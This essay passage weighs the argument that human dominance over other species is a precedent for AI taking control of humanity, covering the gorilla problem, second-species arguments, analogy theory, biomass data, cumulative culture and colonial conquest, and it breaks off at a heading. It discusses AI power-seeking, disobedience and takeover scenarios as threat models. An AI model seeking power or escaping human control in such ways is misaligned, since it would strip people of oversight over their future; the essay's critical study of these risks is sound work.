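# Human dominance of Earth as a precedent for a superior artificial successor

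## The argument from human dominance and how to test it

Humans largely decide what happens to most other animal species. When people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it. People have cleared forests, dammed rivers, bred some animals in the billions and driven others extinct, and no other animal has been able to stop them. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this record as a precedent. They argue that better minds put humans in charge of other species, so machines with better minds than people have could end up in charge of humans.

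The idea has several versions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines, and calls this the gorilla problem. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describe a "second species" argument. Other writers point to bacteria, which changed the planet long before anything had a brain, and ask whether people might be as far behind their successors as bacteria are behind people. In this debate, a successor is a kind of agent that takes over the leading role on Earth from humans, whether or not any humans survive.

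The comparison's value as evidence depends on what caused human dominance and on whether the same cause would operate between AI and people.

### The second species argument

The plainest version is in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Humans dominate other animal species primarily because humans have superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
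2. Therefore, if another "species" appears with abilities superior to human ones, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a longer entry on the group's wiki, leaves out coordination and bases the argument on cognition alone. It also splits line 1 into two parts. The first, that humans hold a unique position, is hardly disputed. The second is the causal claim that cognition is the reason, which people do dispute, since culture and stored knowledge may deserve more of the credit than individual brains. The entry's line 2 is also stronger, claiming that humans would lose control over the future and that the future "will lose most of its value". The claim about value is a judgement about what is good, which no fact about gorillas could establish.

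Lines 2 and 3 entail line 4, so the argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in line 2, which moves from a single case to a rule about all such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts an argument of the same form from Aristotle. In his example, war against the Phocians was bad for their neighbours the Thebans, so war against neighbours is bad, so Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes. The final deduction is valid, but the argument depends on whether one war is enough to support the rule.

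Ngo (2020) states the argument more carefully in *AGI safety from first principles*. He argues that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and if those AIs don't want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo then replaces this summary with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He argues for the second and third claims without appealing to other species. He expects AIs to pursue goals because many training environments reward doing so, and he expects those goals to conflict with human ones because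 human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He treats humans as the best available example of general intelligence but grants that human evolution and AI development "aren't fully analogous".

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likes the argument but calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. His stronger objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI, though he adds that whether they will control enough of it is a further question. *Gentleness and the artificial other* (Carlsmith, 2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and the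 conclusion "That's scary." He uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. That seems about the right use for it, since someone can be scared of an outcome with almost any estimate of how likely it is.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

Line 3 used to be the part of the argument that sounded like science fiction. By December 2026, AI was producing mathematics that people had failed to produce for generations. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets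 a computer check every step. A day later, Lean's users and developers certified the proof after running several independent checkers, and published their reasons in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). These results show superior ability in mathematics, whereas a superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

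In the same month, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano gave public lectures in Toronto on the danger of an AI takeover. Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks. Christiano developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers and had just joined OpenAI's board. He told the audience that there was a high risk of takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he based his definition of takeover on human dominance, so that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. Hinton also argued from precedent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. That is true, but apart from humans, nature also has few examples of a more intelligent system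 controlling a less intelligent one. AI Impacts observes that elephants are cleverer than beetles, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated them.

Christiano also gave two estimates for the coming year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10%. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government at one in three, provided nobody slows down. The two estimates are not strictly comparable because of that condition. They also cover different events, since the first is the chance that an AI will take control and the second is the chance that one able to do so will exist.

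### Superior, invasive, successor

Whether or not they worry about AI, people often conflate three claims: that AI will be superior (more capable than humans), that it will be invasive (spreading without consent and displacing what was there), and that it will be a successor. Any of these could be true while the others were false.

Superiority alone doesn't bring dominance. AI Impacts notes that a calculator beats every human at sums but dominates nobody. A superintelligence would have nearly all skills rather than one, but breadth doesn't bring control by itself either. Chimpanzees have broader abilities than mice but don't control them. An AI that could outthink everyone alive but ran only when somebody asked it a question would be superior to humans without dominating them.

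A computer worm is invasive without being superior. It copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's consent and can disable whole networks, but it has no significant abilities beyond copying. An intelligent invader would also resist removal. Carlsmith remarks that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but that it isn't trying to spread, let alone with more intelligence than the people who want to contain it.

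Succession can happen without an invasion. The AI Impacts list includes a separate argument about loss of control through inferiority. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them, with somebody's consent at every step, until humans no longer steer the future. The list also includes the natural objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software far better than they are at some job. That objection holds as long as the owners can still take the job back. A successor also doesn't have to be better than whatever it replaces. Mammals became the large land animals after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, without having outcompeted them. Machines that kept running after a human catastrophe could likewise take over the planet without being superior to people.

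A successor might also leave its predecessors alive. Powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. AI Impacts counts this against the second species argument, but it only counts against the inference from domination to extinction, since it would have been little comfort to people living under colonial rule.

Carlsmith's 2021 report separates these matters into six premises: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would affect those plans; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed AIs do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of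 damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power; and (6) that loss is a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six holding by 2070 at about 5% when he published the report, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He made both estimates well before the systems of 2026 existed.

Human dominance is some evidence that ability can be turned into power. It is very weak evidence that an AI would seek power, because humans got their appetite for food, land and children from natural selection, while an AI gets its goals from training. Carlsmith argues for AI power-seeking separately, using instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful. This argument doesn't rely on comparisons with animals, so someone could accept it and think the comparison with gorillas irrelevant,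 or the reverse.

### What an argument from analogy needs

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the unfamiliar one the target. The arguer notes that the two are alike in some known respects and that the source has a further feature, then concludes that the target probably or plausibly has it too. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns. For the argument from human dominance, the columns would look something like this.

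| | Source: humans and other animals | Target: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The newcomer plans, learns and invents better than the older party | The same, if AI keeps improving |
| Difference | The older party had no hand in making the newcomer | Humans design, train and run the newcomer |
| Difference | The newcomer feeds itself and reproduces by itself | The newcomer needs chips, electricity and, so far, people |
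| Outcome | The newcomer controls the older party's fate | The newcomer may control the older party's fate |

Each row shows a similarity or a difference, which Hesse called a horizontal relation. She called the relations within a column vertical and required them to be causal, meaning that something in the upper rows must help produce the outcome at the bottom. She also held that an analogy fails if the target lacks a feature essential to that causal relation.

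Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, though many people have done it. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they give the conclusion very little support. An added similarity can even make a conclusion less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, because it is colder. But cold is bad for life, so the warmer ancient planet was more likely to have supported it.

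Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, turns this into two conditions. The source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the predicted one, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. Some philosophers think even this is too general. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses John Norton's view that no universal scheme makes analogies work and that each depends on some local fact about the two cases. The disagreement hardly matters here, because both views require finding out why humans came to dominate.

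Carlsmith's point that people build AI, whereas chimpanzees did not build humans, may be the critical difference between the two cases. The analogy would fail if people's control over how they make an AI also gave them control over what it later does. If it doesn't, having built the AI gives people little advantage over the chimpanzees.

### When a precedent is evidence

An analogy can be good enough to make an idea worth investigating and still say little about how probable the idea is. For probability, the thing to ask is how much more one would expect to see the precedent if the general rule were true than if it were false. The ratio of those two chances is the likelihood ratio, and it works by multiplication:

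odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the rule is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the rule that a newcomer with much greater cognitive ability usually ends up controlling the older party. The evidence is that humans came to control the fate of the other great apes. To illustrate with invented numbers, say this had a 90% chance of happening if the rule is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the evidence raises the probability of the rule to about 43%.

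If a writer went looking for a vivid case in which the cleverer party won, the chance of finding one would be close to 100% whether or not the rule were true, because Earth has millions of species. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 20%. The case may still help readers picture what a takeover would be like, but it doesn't count as evidence for the rule.

The test also has to include cases that went the other way. If the rule were true, chimpanzees would probably have ended up controlling mice. We can give their failure to do so a 20% chance if the rule is true and an 80% chance if it is false, for a ratio of one quarter. If the two cases are independent, their ratios multiply to 3 × ¼ = ¾, which lowers the odds to 3 to 16 and the probability to about 16%, a little below where it started. A defender of the rule will answer that it only applies above some threshold, perhaps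 once a species can build up technology over generations. That is a sensible repair, but it leaves humans as the only species above the threshold, so the only support for the revised rule is the case it was adjusted to fit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an analogy's content can be expressed as a single proposition, as the formula requires. Everyone also knew about humans and gorillas long before they had an opinion about AI, so the comparison isn't new evidence. The calculation is best treated as a check on how strongly a case can support a conclusion. The 43% also applies only to the rule about newcomers. If humans won through something that AI lacks, that rule could hold for every animal that ever lived and still not apply to machines.

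### Five questions for the cases

Other cases can help with this, provided they are not chosen for their outcomes. The points above determine what we need to know about each case.

1. What gave the newcomer its advantage? This is Hesse's causal link. If a newcomer won through disease, sheer numbers or the absence of predators, its success says little about what intelligence can do, though it may say something about what copying can do.
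2. Did both parties need the same resources? Without an overlap there may be nothing to fight over, however unequal the two are. Data centres need land, water and electricity, and so do people.
3. Who brought the newcomer about, and who controlled its reproduction? Nobody planned humans. People do plan AI systems, and for the most part they still decide which ones to copy.
4. Did the newcomer depend on the earlier party? Dependence gives the newcomer a reason to keep the earlier party going, and gives the earlier party something to bargain with. It can also run out: an AI that needs people to build its chips and repair its power lines is in a different position from one with robots that do both.
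5. What became of the earlier party? "Dominated" covers a great deal, from extinction through captivity and breeding for slaughter to a life that goes on much as before in a smaller area, and a precedent for one of these is not automatically a precedent for the rest.

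## How humans came to transform the planet

The human brain was close to its present size by about 300,000 years ago, but people have made most of their changes to the planet in the last two centuries. Anyone who credits human dominance to intelligence has to explain the delay. Whatever ended it may also be what an AI would need to dominate people.

### The size of the change

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the total weight of all their living members. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of all life. They counted only carbon, so that differences in water content would not distort the comparison. They estimated about 0.06 gigatons of carbon for humans, 0.1 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals, so people and their livestock make up about 96% of the world's mammals by weight.

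A 2023 revision by some of the same researchers barely changed this. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives the new shares as 36% for humans, 59% for livestock and pets, and 5% for wild mammals. The human figure is easy to check because 7.95 billion people at an average of 50 kilograms, children included, weigh 398 million tonnes. For livestock, the researchers multiplied the United Nations' counts of farm animals by typical weights in each region. Wild mammals are much harder to estimate because usable population counts exist for only about 6% of land species. Those species account for most of the weight, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

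Santini and colleagues disputed the revision's estimate of about 20 million tonnes for all wild land mammals. Working from local population densities, they got 55 million tonnes for 158 species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that ten species made up about 85% of those 55 million tonnes, and that the method implied far more animals than specialists think exist. The dispute has little effect on the comparison with humans. Even if wild land mammals weighed 100 million tonnes, people would still outweigh them four to one.

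Comparisons with the world before humans are less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals was once about seven times what it is now. The decline includes extinctions that early hunters helped cause. The older figure comes from a 2008 estimate by Anthony Barnosky. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, a critique of how people have used these numbers, points out that Barnosky acknowledged having to choose his inputs, but that the media and campaigners who repeat the result have mostly left out the uncertainty.

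Total weight is a poor measure of control over the planet. Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, weigh nearly as much as humanity, and bacteria weigh more than a thousand times as much. Unlike krill, people build things, and *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the mass of the solid objects that people have made and still use, most of them concrete and gravel, with that of all living things. The researchers added up yearly records of the materials going into construction and manufacturing, then subtracted what people had demolished or thrown away. In 1900 the objects weighed 3% as much as living things, excluding water. Their mass has since doubled about every 20 years, and it overtook that of living things in 2020, give or take six years. Counting the water in living things moves the date to about 2037.

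A margin of six years looks narrow for a sum of this kind. In *Delineating the technosphere*, Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar total of about a trillion tonnes, roughly half of it buildings and a third transport infrastructure. But they warn that estimates for single categories are often uncertain by more than a factor of three. The total may be more certain than its parts, since some errors will cancel. If it were also wrong by a factor of three, the crossing would move about 32 years earlier or later, given a doubling time of 20 years.

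People have also roughly halved the mass of the world's plants. Researchers estimate this by comparing current vegetation with what would probably grow if nobody farmed, grazed or logged the land. Estimates of the area affected vary more because they depend on what counts as use. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, reports that people have altered 70% of the land that could support plants, while *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production alone uses over a quarter of all land. "Altered" land can include both car parks and lightly grazed savanna, so the 70% figure shows how far human influence reaches, not how much land people manage closely.

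Energy use shows most clearly when humans transformed the planet. *Extraordinary human energy consumption and resultant geological impacts* estimates that people have used about 22 zettajoules (a zettajoule is a thousand billion billion joules) since around 1950, against 14.6 zettajoules in the preceding 11,700 years. If the recent period is about 70 years, that is some 250 times as much per year. The older total depends on assumptions about how much food and firewood people used, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. World energy supply reached 600 exajoules, or 0.6 zettajoules, in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that human technology converts energy at about half the rate at which land plants store it above ground. Fossil fuels supplied 86.2% of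 the 2025 total, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, but this way of counting inflates their share because it includes all the energy in the fuel, much of which engines and power stations lose as heat.

*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates movement by multiplying the total weight of each kind of animal by the distance it travels in a year. The figure for humans was 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres (range 3,400 to 7,000), about 40 times the best estimate for all wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods together. Human movement has also grown 40-fold since 1850. The population grew six- or sevenfold in that time, so the rest of the increase came from people travelling further, mostly in cars and on motorcycles, rather than from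 any change in human bodies or brains.

### From stone tools to science

Our ancestors were making tools more than two million years ago, when they numbered perhaps a few hundred thousand. Sharp stones gave them access to meat and hide despite their small teeth. People were using fire regularly by about 400,000 years ago, and cooking made food easier to digest. This may have helped supply energy for the brain, which makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Klotz (2026) recounts in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, holds that better food allowed the gut to shrink, freeing energy for a larger brain. Fire also let a few people change a whole landscape by burning off old vegetation to drive game or encourage fresh growth.

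Language and teaching let discoveries outlast the people who made them. Someone can learn that a plant is poisonous without seeing it kill anyone, and can learn a recipe without knowing why each step is needed. This let people move into new climates much faster than their bodies could adapt. Arctic hunters, for example, kept warm in fitted clothes that they sewed from animal fur.

Farming began about 11,000 years ago, when our species had existed for more than 280,000 years. People in several parts of the world took it up independently within a few thousand years of one another, after the last ice age ended. A new mental ability does not easily explain this timing, because these populations had long lived apart. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that ice-age climates were too dry and unstable for farming to succeed, and that the warmer, steadier climate afterwards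 made it possible. A farmed field feeds many more people than the same area of wild land. Stored grain could also feed people who did not grow it, such as smiths, scribes and soldiers.

Farming societies ran on recent sunlight, which reached them through crops, firewood, draught animals, wind and flowing water, so getting more energy usually meant using more land. Coal, and later oil and gas, eased that limit by supplying energy from sunlight that plants had stored over millions of years. Science then made the search for new techniques into an occupation, with published results that strangers could check and build on. Synthetic fertiliser depended on both fossil fuels and science. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and factories used fossil fuel to run the process. By common estimates, the resulting fertiliser now helps grow the food of about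 half of humanity.

Galbraith and colleagues describe how tools multiply human effort with a short equation:

dx/dt = A × N × T × ε

Here dx/dt is the rate at which people produce something, such as tonnes of fish per day. A is the time each person spends on the activity, N is the number of people, T is the mass of tools they use, and ε (epsilon) stands for everything else that affects efficiency. If the same people work the same hours, doubling their tools doubles their output. Tools also help produce more tools, as when mining machines supply the steel for more mining machines, so T can grow exponentially. The mass of human-made things has grown by a little over 3% a year since 1900, which is consistent with exponential growth. In practice, doubling the tools does not always double the output. In traffic jams, for example, more vehicles make transport less efficient.

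Brain size could enter the equation only through ε, along with skill, organisation and scientific knowledge. Of these, only brain size has hardly changed since farming began. Galbraith and colleagues also looked at ethnographers' lists of the objects used in two hunter-gatherer societies. The list for the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari has 20 kinds of object, and the one for the Nuvugmiut of northern Alaska has 36. The researchers removed services, raw materials and components from a United Nations classification of products, which left 389 classes of finished goods. People with the same kind of brain used the objects on all three lists, though the lists are not strictly comparable.

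A large brain can be necessary for human dominance even if brain size stayed constant as that dominance grew. No chimpanzee population would have developed the steam engine in another 300,000 years, however good the climate. But the timing rules out the simplest account, in which dominance soon follows the appearance of a sufficiently large brain.

### Clever individuals or accumulated knowledge

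Steven Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) makes a good case for the importance of individual intelligence. It argues that people can work out a trap or a poison within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, while plants and animals need many generations to evolve new defences, so prey species fall behind. Pinker thought that people also relied on one another, and that reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation because each made the others more useful.

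*The cultural niche* (2011), by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, argues that people are not nearly clever enough for individual intelligence to explain human success. It credits cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Henrich often illustrates this with stranded explorers, such as Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in 1861 at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned to make flour from nardoo, a local fern, but despite ordinary human intelligence and an urgent need for food, they left out some of the steps the Yandruwandha used to prepare it. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the two men wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha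 took him in.

Experiments with apes and children support part of this view. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children scored about 74% and both apes roughly 35%. Some primatologists objected that the testers were human, which gave the children an advantage on the social tests. That is a fair objection to the size of the social gap, but it doesn't explain why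 the chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tests.

Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues tested how well different species build on what they have already learned in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. Children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won, and those who received more of this help got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins mostly used the box to get food for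 themselves.

Two experiments published in 2024 showed that learning something from others that one could not have invented is not unique to humans and doesn't need a large brain. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia for three months, and none of them solved it. After the researchers trained two chimpanzees to solve it, 14 others learned from them. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a task in which they had to push one tab out of the way before they could push a second and reach sugar. No bee worked this out alone, even after many days, and the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step to train the first demonstrators. Five of 15 untrained bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned both steps without ever getting that extra reward.

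In both experiments, though, people supplied the invention, and neither the chimpanzees nor the bees added a third step. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in the same year that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended: people can keep recombining what they know without reaching an obvious limit. This seems to describe how humans differ from other animals better than the older claim that only humans accumulate culture.

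The two camps also disagree less than their slogans imply. Copying a long procedure accurately, guessing what a teacher means and explaining a step to a friend all take intelligence. The experiments are evidence against the idea that humans came to dominate because each of them is much better than an ape at solving physical problems. The human advantage seems to lie in the abilities that let people use one another's solutions, and in the enormous stock of solutions that now exists.

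### Conquest without a difference in intelligence

Colonial conquest is a useful test because both sides belonged to the same species. The Spanish took over the Aztec and Inca empires within a few decades of reaching the Americas, yet there is no good evidence that they were born cleverer than the Aztecs or the Incas.

Several writers on AI use these conquests as precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque each took control of far larger populations with modest advantages in technology and experience, so an AI might not need to be vastly superior to do the same. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, adds the Norman conquest of England and the British colonisation of Australia. It argues from Pizarro's example that "a small,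 cognitively superior system" only needs to capture a few critical levers of power. Pizarro's 168 men weren't cognitively superior, but they had steel weapons and horses that the Incas had never faced, and they arrived at the end of a civil war.

Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs during the war with Cortés, though the Spanish had not planned this. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Without them, his few hundred Spaniards would very probably have lost. The conquests are therefore weak evidence for what superior thinking can do, but good evidence that a newcomer can take control without it if it has better tools, some luck and help from people who dislike their rulers.

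An AI no cleverer than people could still be dangerous, since it might find allies among them. But the weaker side can also learn to use better tools. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses within decades of the Spanish invasion, changed their tactics to deal with cavalry, and kept most of their territory for more than two centuries. People facing an AI whose advantage lay in its technology might likewise adopt that technology, but they could not learn to think a thousand times faster if its advantage lay in speed of thought.

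### What a clever machine would still need

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of technology to argue against the usual picture of superintelligence. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Prehistoric people would regard modern humans, who can alter the climate, as something like superintelligent, although the two differ very little biologically. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap in power to knowledge and tools, and they consider AI one more tool. They conclude that people should worry less about how intelligent AI becomes and more about how much power it gets, which they think people can limit through oversight, restricted access and ordinary engineering safeguards. They also expect that people equipped with AI will remain hard to beat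 at tasks such as forecasting world events.

If this is right, something smarter than us would not necessarily be in charge of us. A genius without tools or allies would be in the same position as Burke and Wills, the explorers who died in the Australian interior.

An AI system would not start in that position, however. Ngo granted in 2020 that human dominance owes much to cumulative culture, and used this to argue that AI could go further. Language models begin with the written record of human culture, which no person could read in a lifetime. Claude, which helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, had centuries of people's mathematics to learn from. Copying a trained model takes very little time compared with raising and educating another person. People have to put what they know into sentences that a listener must interpret, but copies of a model can share what they learn directly, as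 Geoffrey Hinton has often described. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different material, then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy benefits from all of the material.

Hinton's method only works between copies of the same network, so two different models still have to communicate by text or some other output. Much of what people know how to do has also never been written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Engineers at a chip factory, for example, have this kind of knowledge about their machines. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that much knowledge has to come from trials in the real world. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly an AI designs it.

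These limits would slow an AI more than they would stop it, and the equation for human output suggests why. Throughout history, N, the number of people available to do the work, has grown through births, and each new worker has taken many years to raise. If AI and robots could do the same work, factories could make workers. Factories are already part of T, so growth in tools would also increase N. Galbraith and colleagues mention that general-purpose robots would not fit easily into any of their categories of human-made things. A chatbot is far from this stage because other people own the server it runs on, the power station and the factory. On the culture view, control of physical technology is therefore a better warning sign than scores on reasoning tests.

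### Whether intelligence lasts

Klotz questions the assumption, shared by both sides of the debate about human dominance, that general intelligence has been a success. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, compared with more than 450 million for horseshoe crabs and more than 400 million for sharks. Traits such as small size, a broad diet and burrowing helped animals survive the great mass extinctions, but researchers have not found that intelligence did. Klotz also cites a study in which mammals with larger brains faced a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. His main claim, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that produces threats to the survival of its own species, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He thinks an AI that shared human values would inherit the same liability,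 because the danger comes from being able to change the world faster than one can predict the results.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because humans are one species, whereas "horseshoe crabs" and "sharks" are groups in which many species have come and gone. Slow breeding results from growing large brains inside mammals and has no obvious counterpart in software. Klotz also notes that people took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, and infers that general intelligence quickly and predictably leads a species to endanger itself. But by the same dates, people lived with that intelligence for nearly 97% of their history without any such danger. This fits better with the view that accumulated technology is what makes a species dangerous to itself and others.

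Klotz is right that 300,000 years is too short to show that intelligence favours long survival. But this barely weakens the case for expecting an AI takeover, since a successor that destroyed itself after a thousand years would still have taken over. His argument is a better reply to people who would welcome such a successor because they expect it to last.

### Technology as the agent of change

The geologist Peter Haff reversed the view that humans transformed the planet with technology as their means. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) argued that large-scale technology follows its own dynamics and that most people cannot significantly influence it. He calls the whole system the technosphere, which *Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) defines as including roads, computers, domestic animals, governments and most of the world's people. Nobody designed it, and it grew piecemeal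 through feedback, as each new machine or institution made others possible, until it became too complex for anyone to understand or direct.

Haff's account has three rules. First, every system has an intrinsic purpose, its own survival, though Haff adds that this implies no consciousness or intention. Second, the system's parts act to support that purpose. Third, the system makes sure that they do, by enabling, rewarding or compelling them. For example, a commuter who needs wages to pay for food and rent will travel to work each day and help keep some part of the system running, whatever they think of the system as a whole. In exchange they get food, heating and medicine, which they could not easily get otherwise. Galbraith and colleagues cite estimates that no more than a few million people could live without technology of this kind.

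In *We Are the Aliens*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf uses the word "dataome" for all the information that people carry outside their genes, from cave paintings and books to the contents of data centres. He regards it as a symbiotic partner of humanity with interests of its own, and compares its arrival, on a geological timescale, to an alien invasion. Shakespeare's plays have lasted because people go to great trouble to copy and reprint them, much as genes last by being copied in the gene's-eye view of life, which treats organisms as temporary vehicles for information. Scharf estimated that digital electronics used 3% to 4% of the world's electricity. He warned that if growth continued, within about 20 years they would need as much electricity as the whole world was generating when he wrote.

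Both writers describe something real. An individual can't stop using the electricity grid without giving up most of modern life, and competing firms often adopt a technology that none of them would have chosen. But talk of purposes and interests explains less than it seems to. A hurricane is also an organised system that consumes energy, yet it does nothing to keep itself going once it leaves warm water. People copy plays, and they have let most of the plays ever written disappear. Galbraith and colleagues exclude humans and their institutions from their definition of the technosphere, partly because including them makes it hard to say what people choose. Haff replies to such critics that a detached, physical view shows which human goals are achievable.

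People have had mixed success in deliberately controlling the system. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers almost entirely stopped making them, which shows that people can remove a component when a substitute exists. They have had much less success in reducing the system's use of energy. More than thirty years after governments signed the first climate treaty, the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) reported that world energy supply had grown by another 1.7% in a year. Haff would have predicted this growth, but billions of people wanting to be richer would also explain it.

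If Haff is right that people have never controlled the technosphere, an AI could not take that control from them. The danger would lie in their being parts of a system that, in Haff's account, provides for them because it can't run without their work. Robots and AI that could do the work would remove that reason to provide for people, even if no machine ever wanted power or became hostile to anyone.

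## Great apes under human control

Stuart Russell introduced the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about keeping AI under human control. He writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas "created (accidentally, to be sure)" the lineage that led to humans. If gorillas could tell us how they feel about this, Russell expects they would be very unhappy, because their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Butterick quotes the passage in *Domination* and says Russell chose gorillas deliberately, because people recognise them as intelligent and feel some kinship with them.

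In a 2017 talk, Russell described the worry as a queasy feeling about making something smarter than your own species. He said that the only thing people could do about the feeling was stop developing AI, and that anyone who wants to continue has to work out exactly what would go wrong. His answer is that people will give machines goals that leave out something they care about, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The gorilla problem is therefore a question about the future of humans, and Russell doesn't treat the gorillas' fate as an answer to it. Gorillas can show how a species fares when another one controls its future.

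### How many gorillas are left

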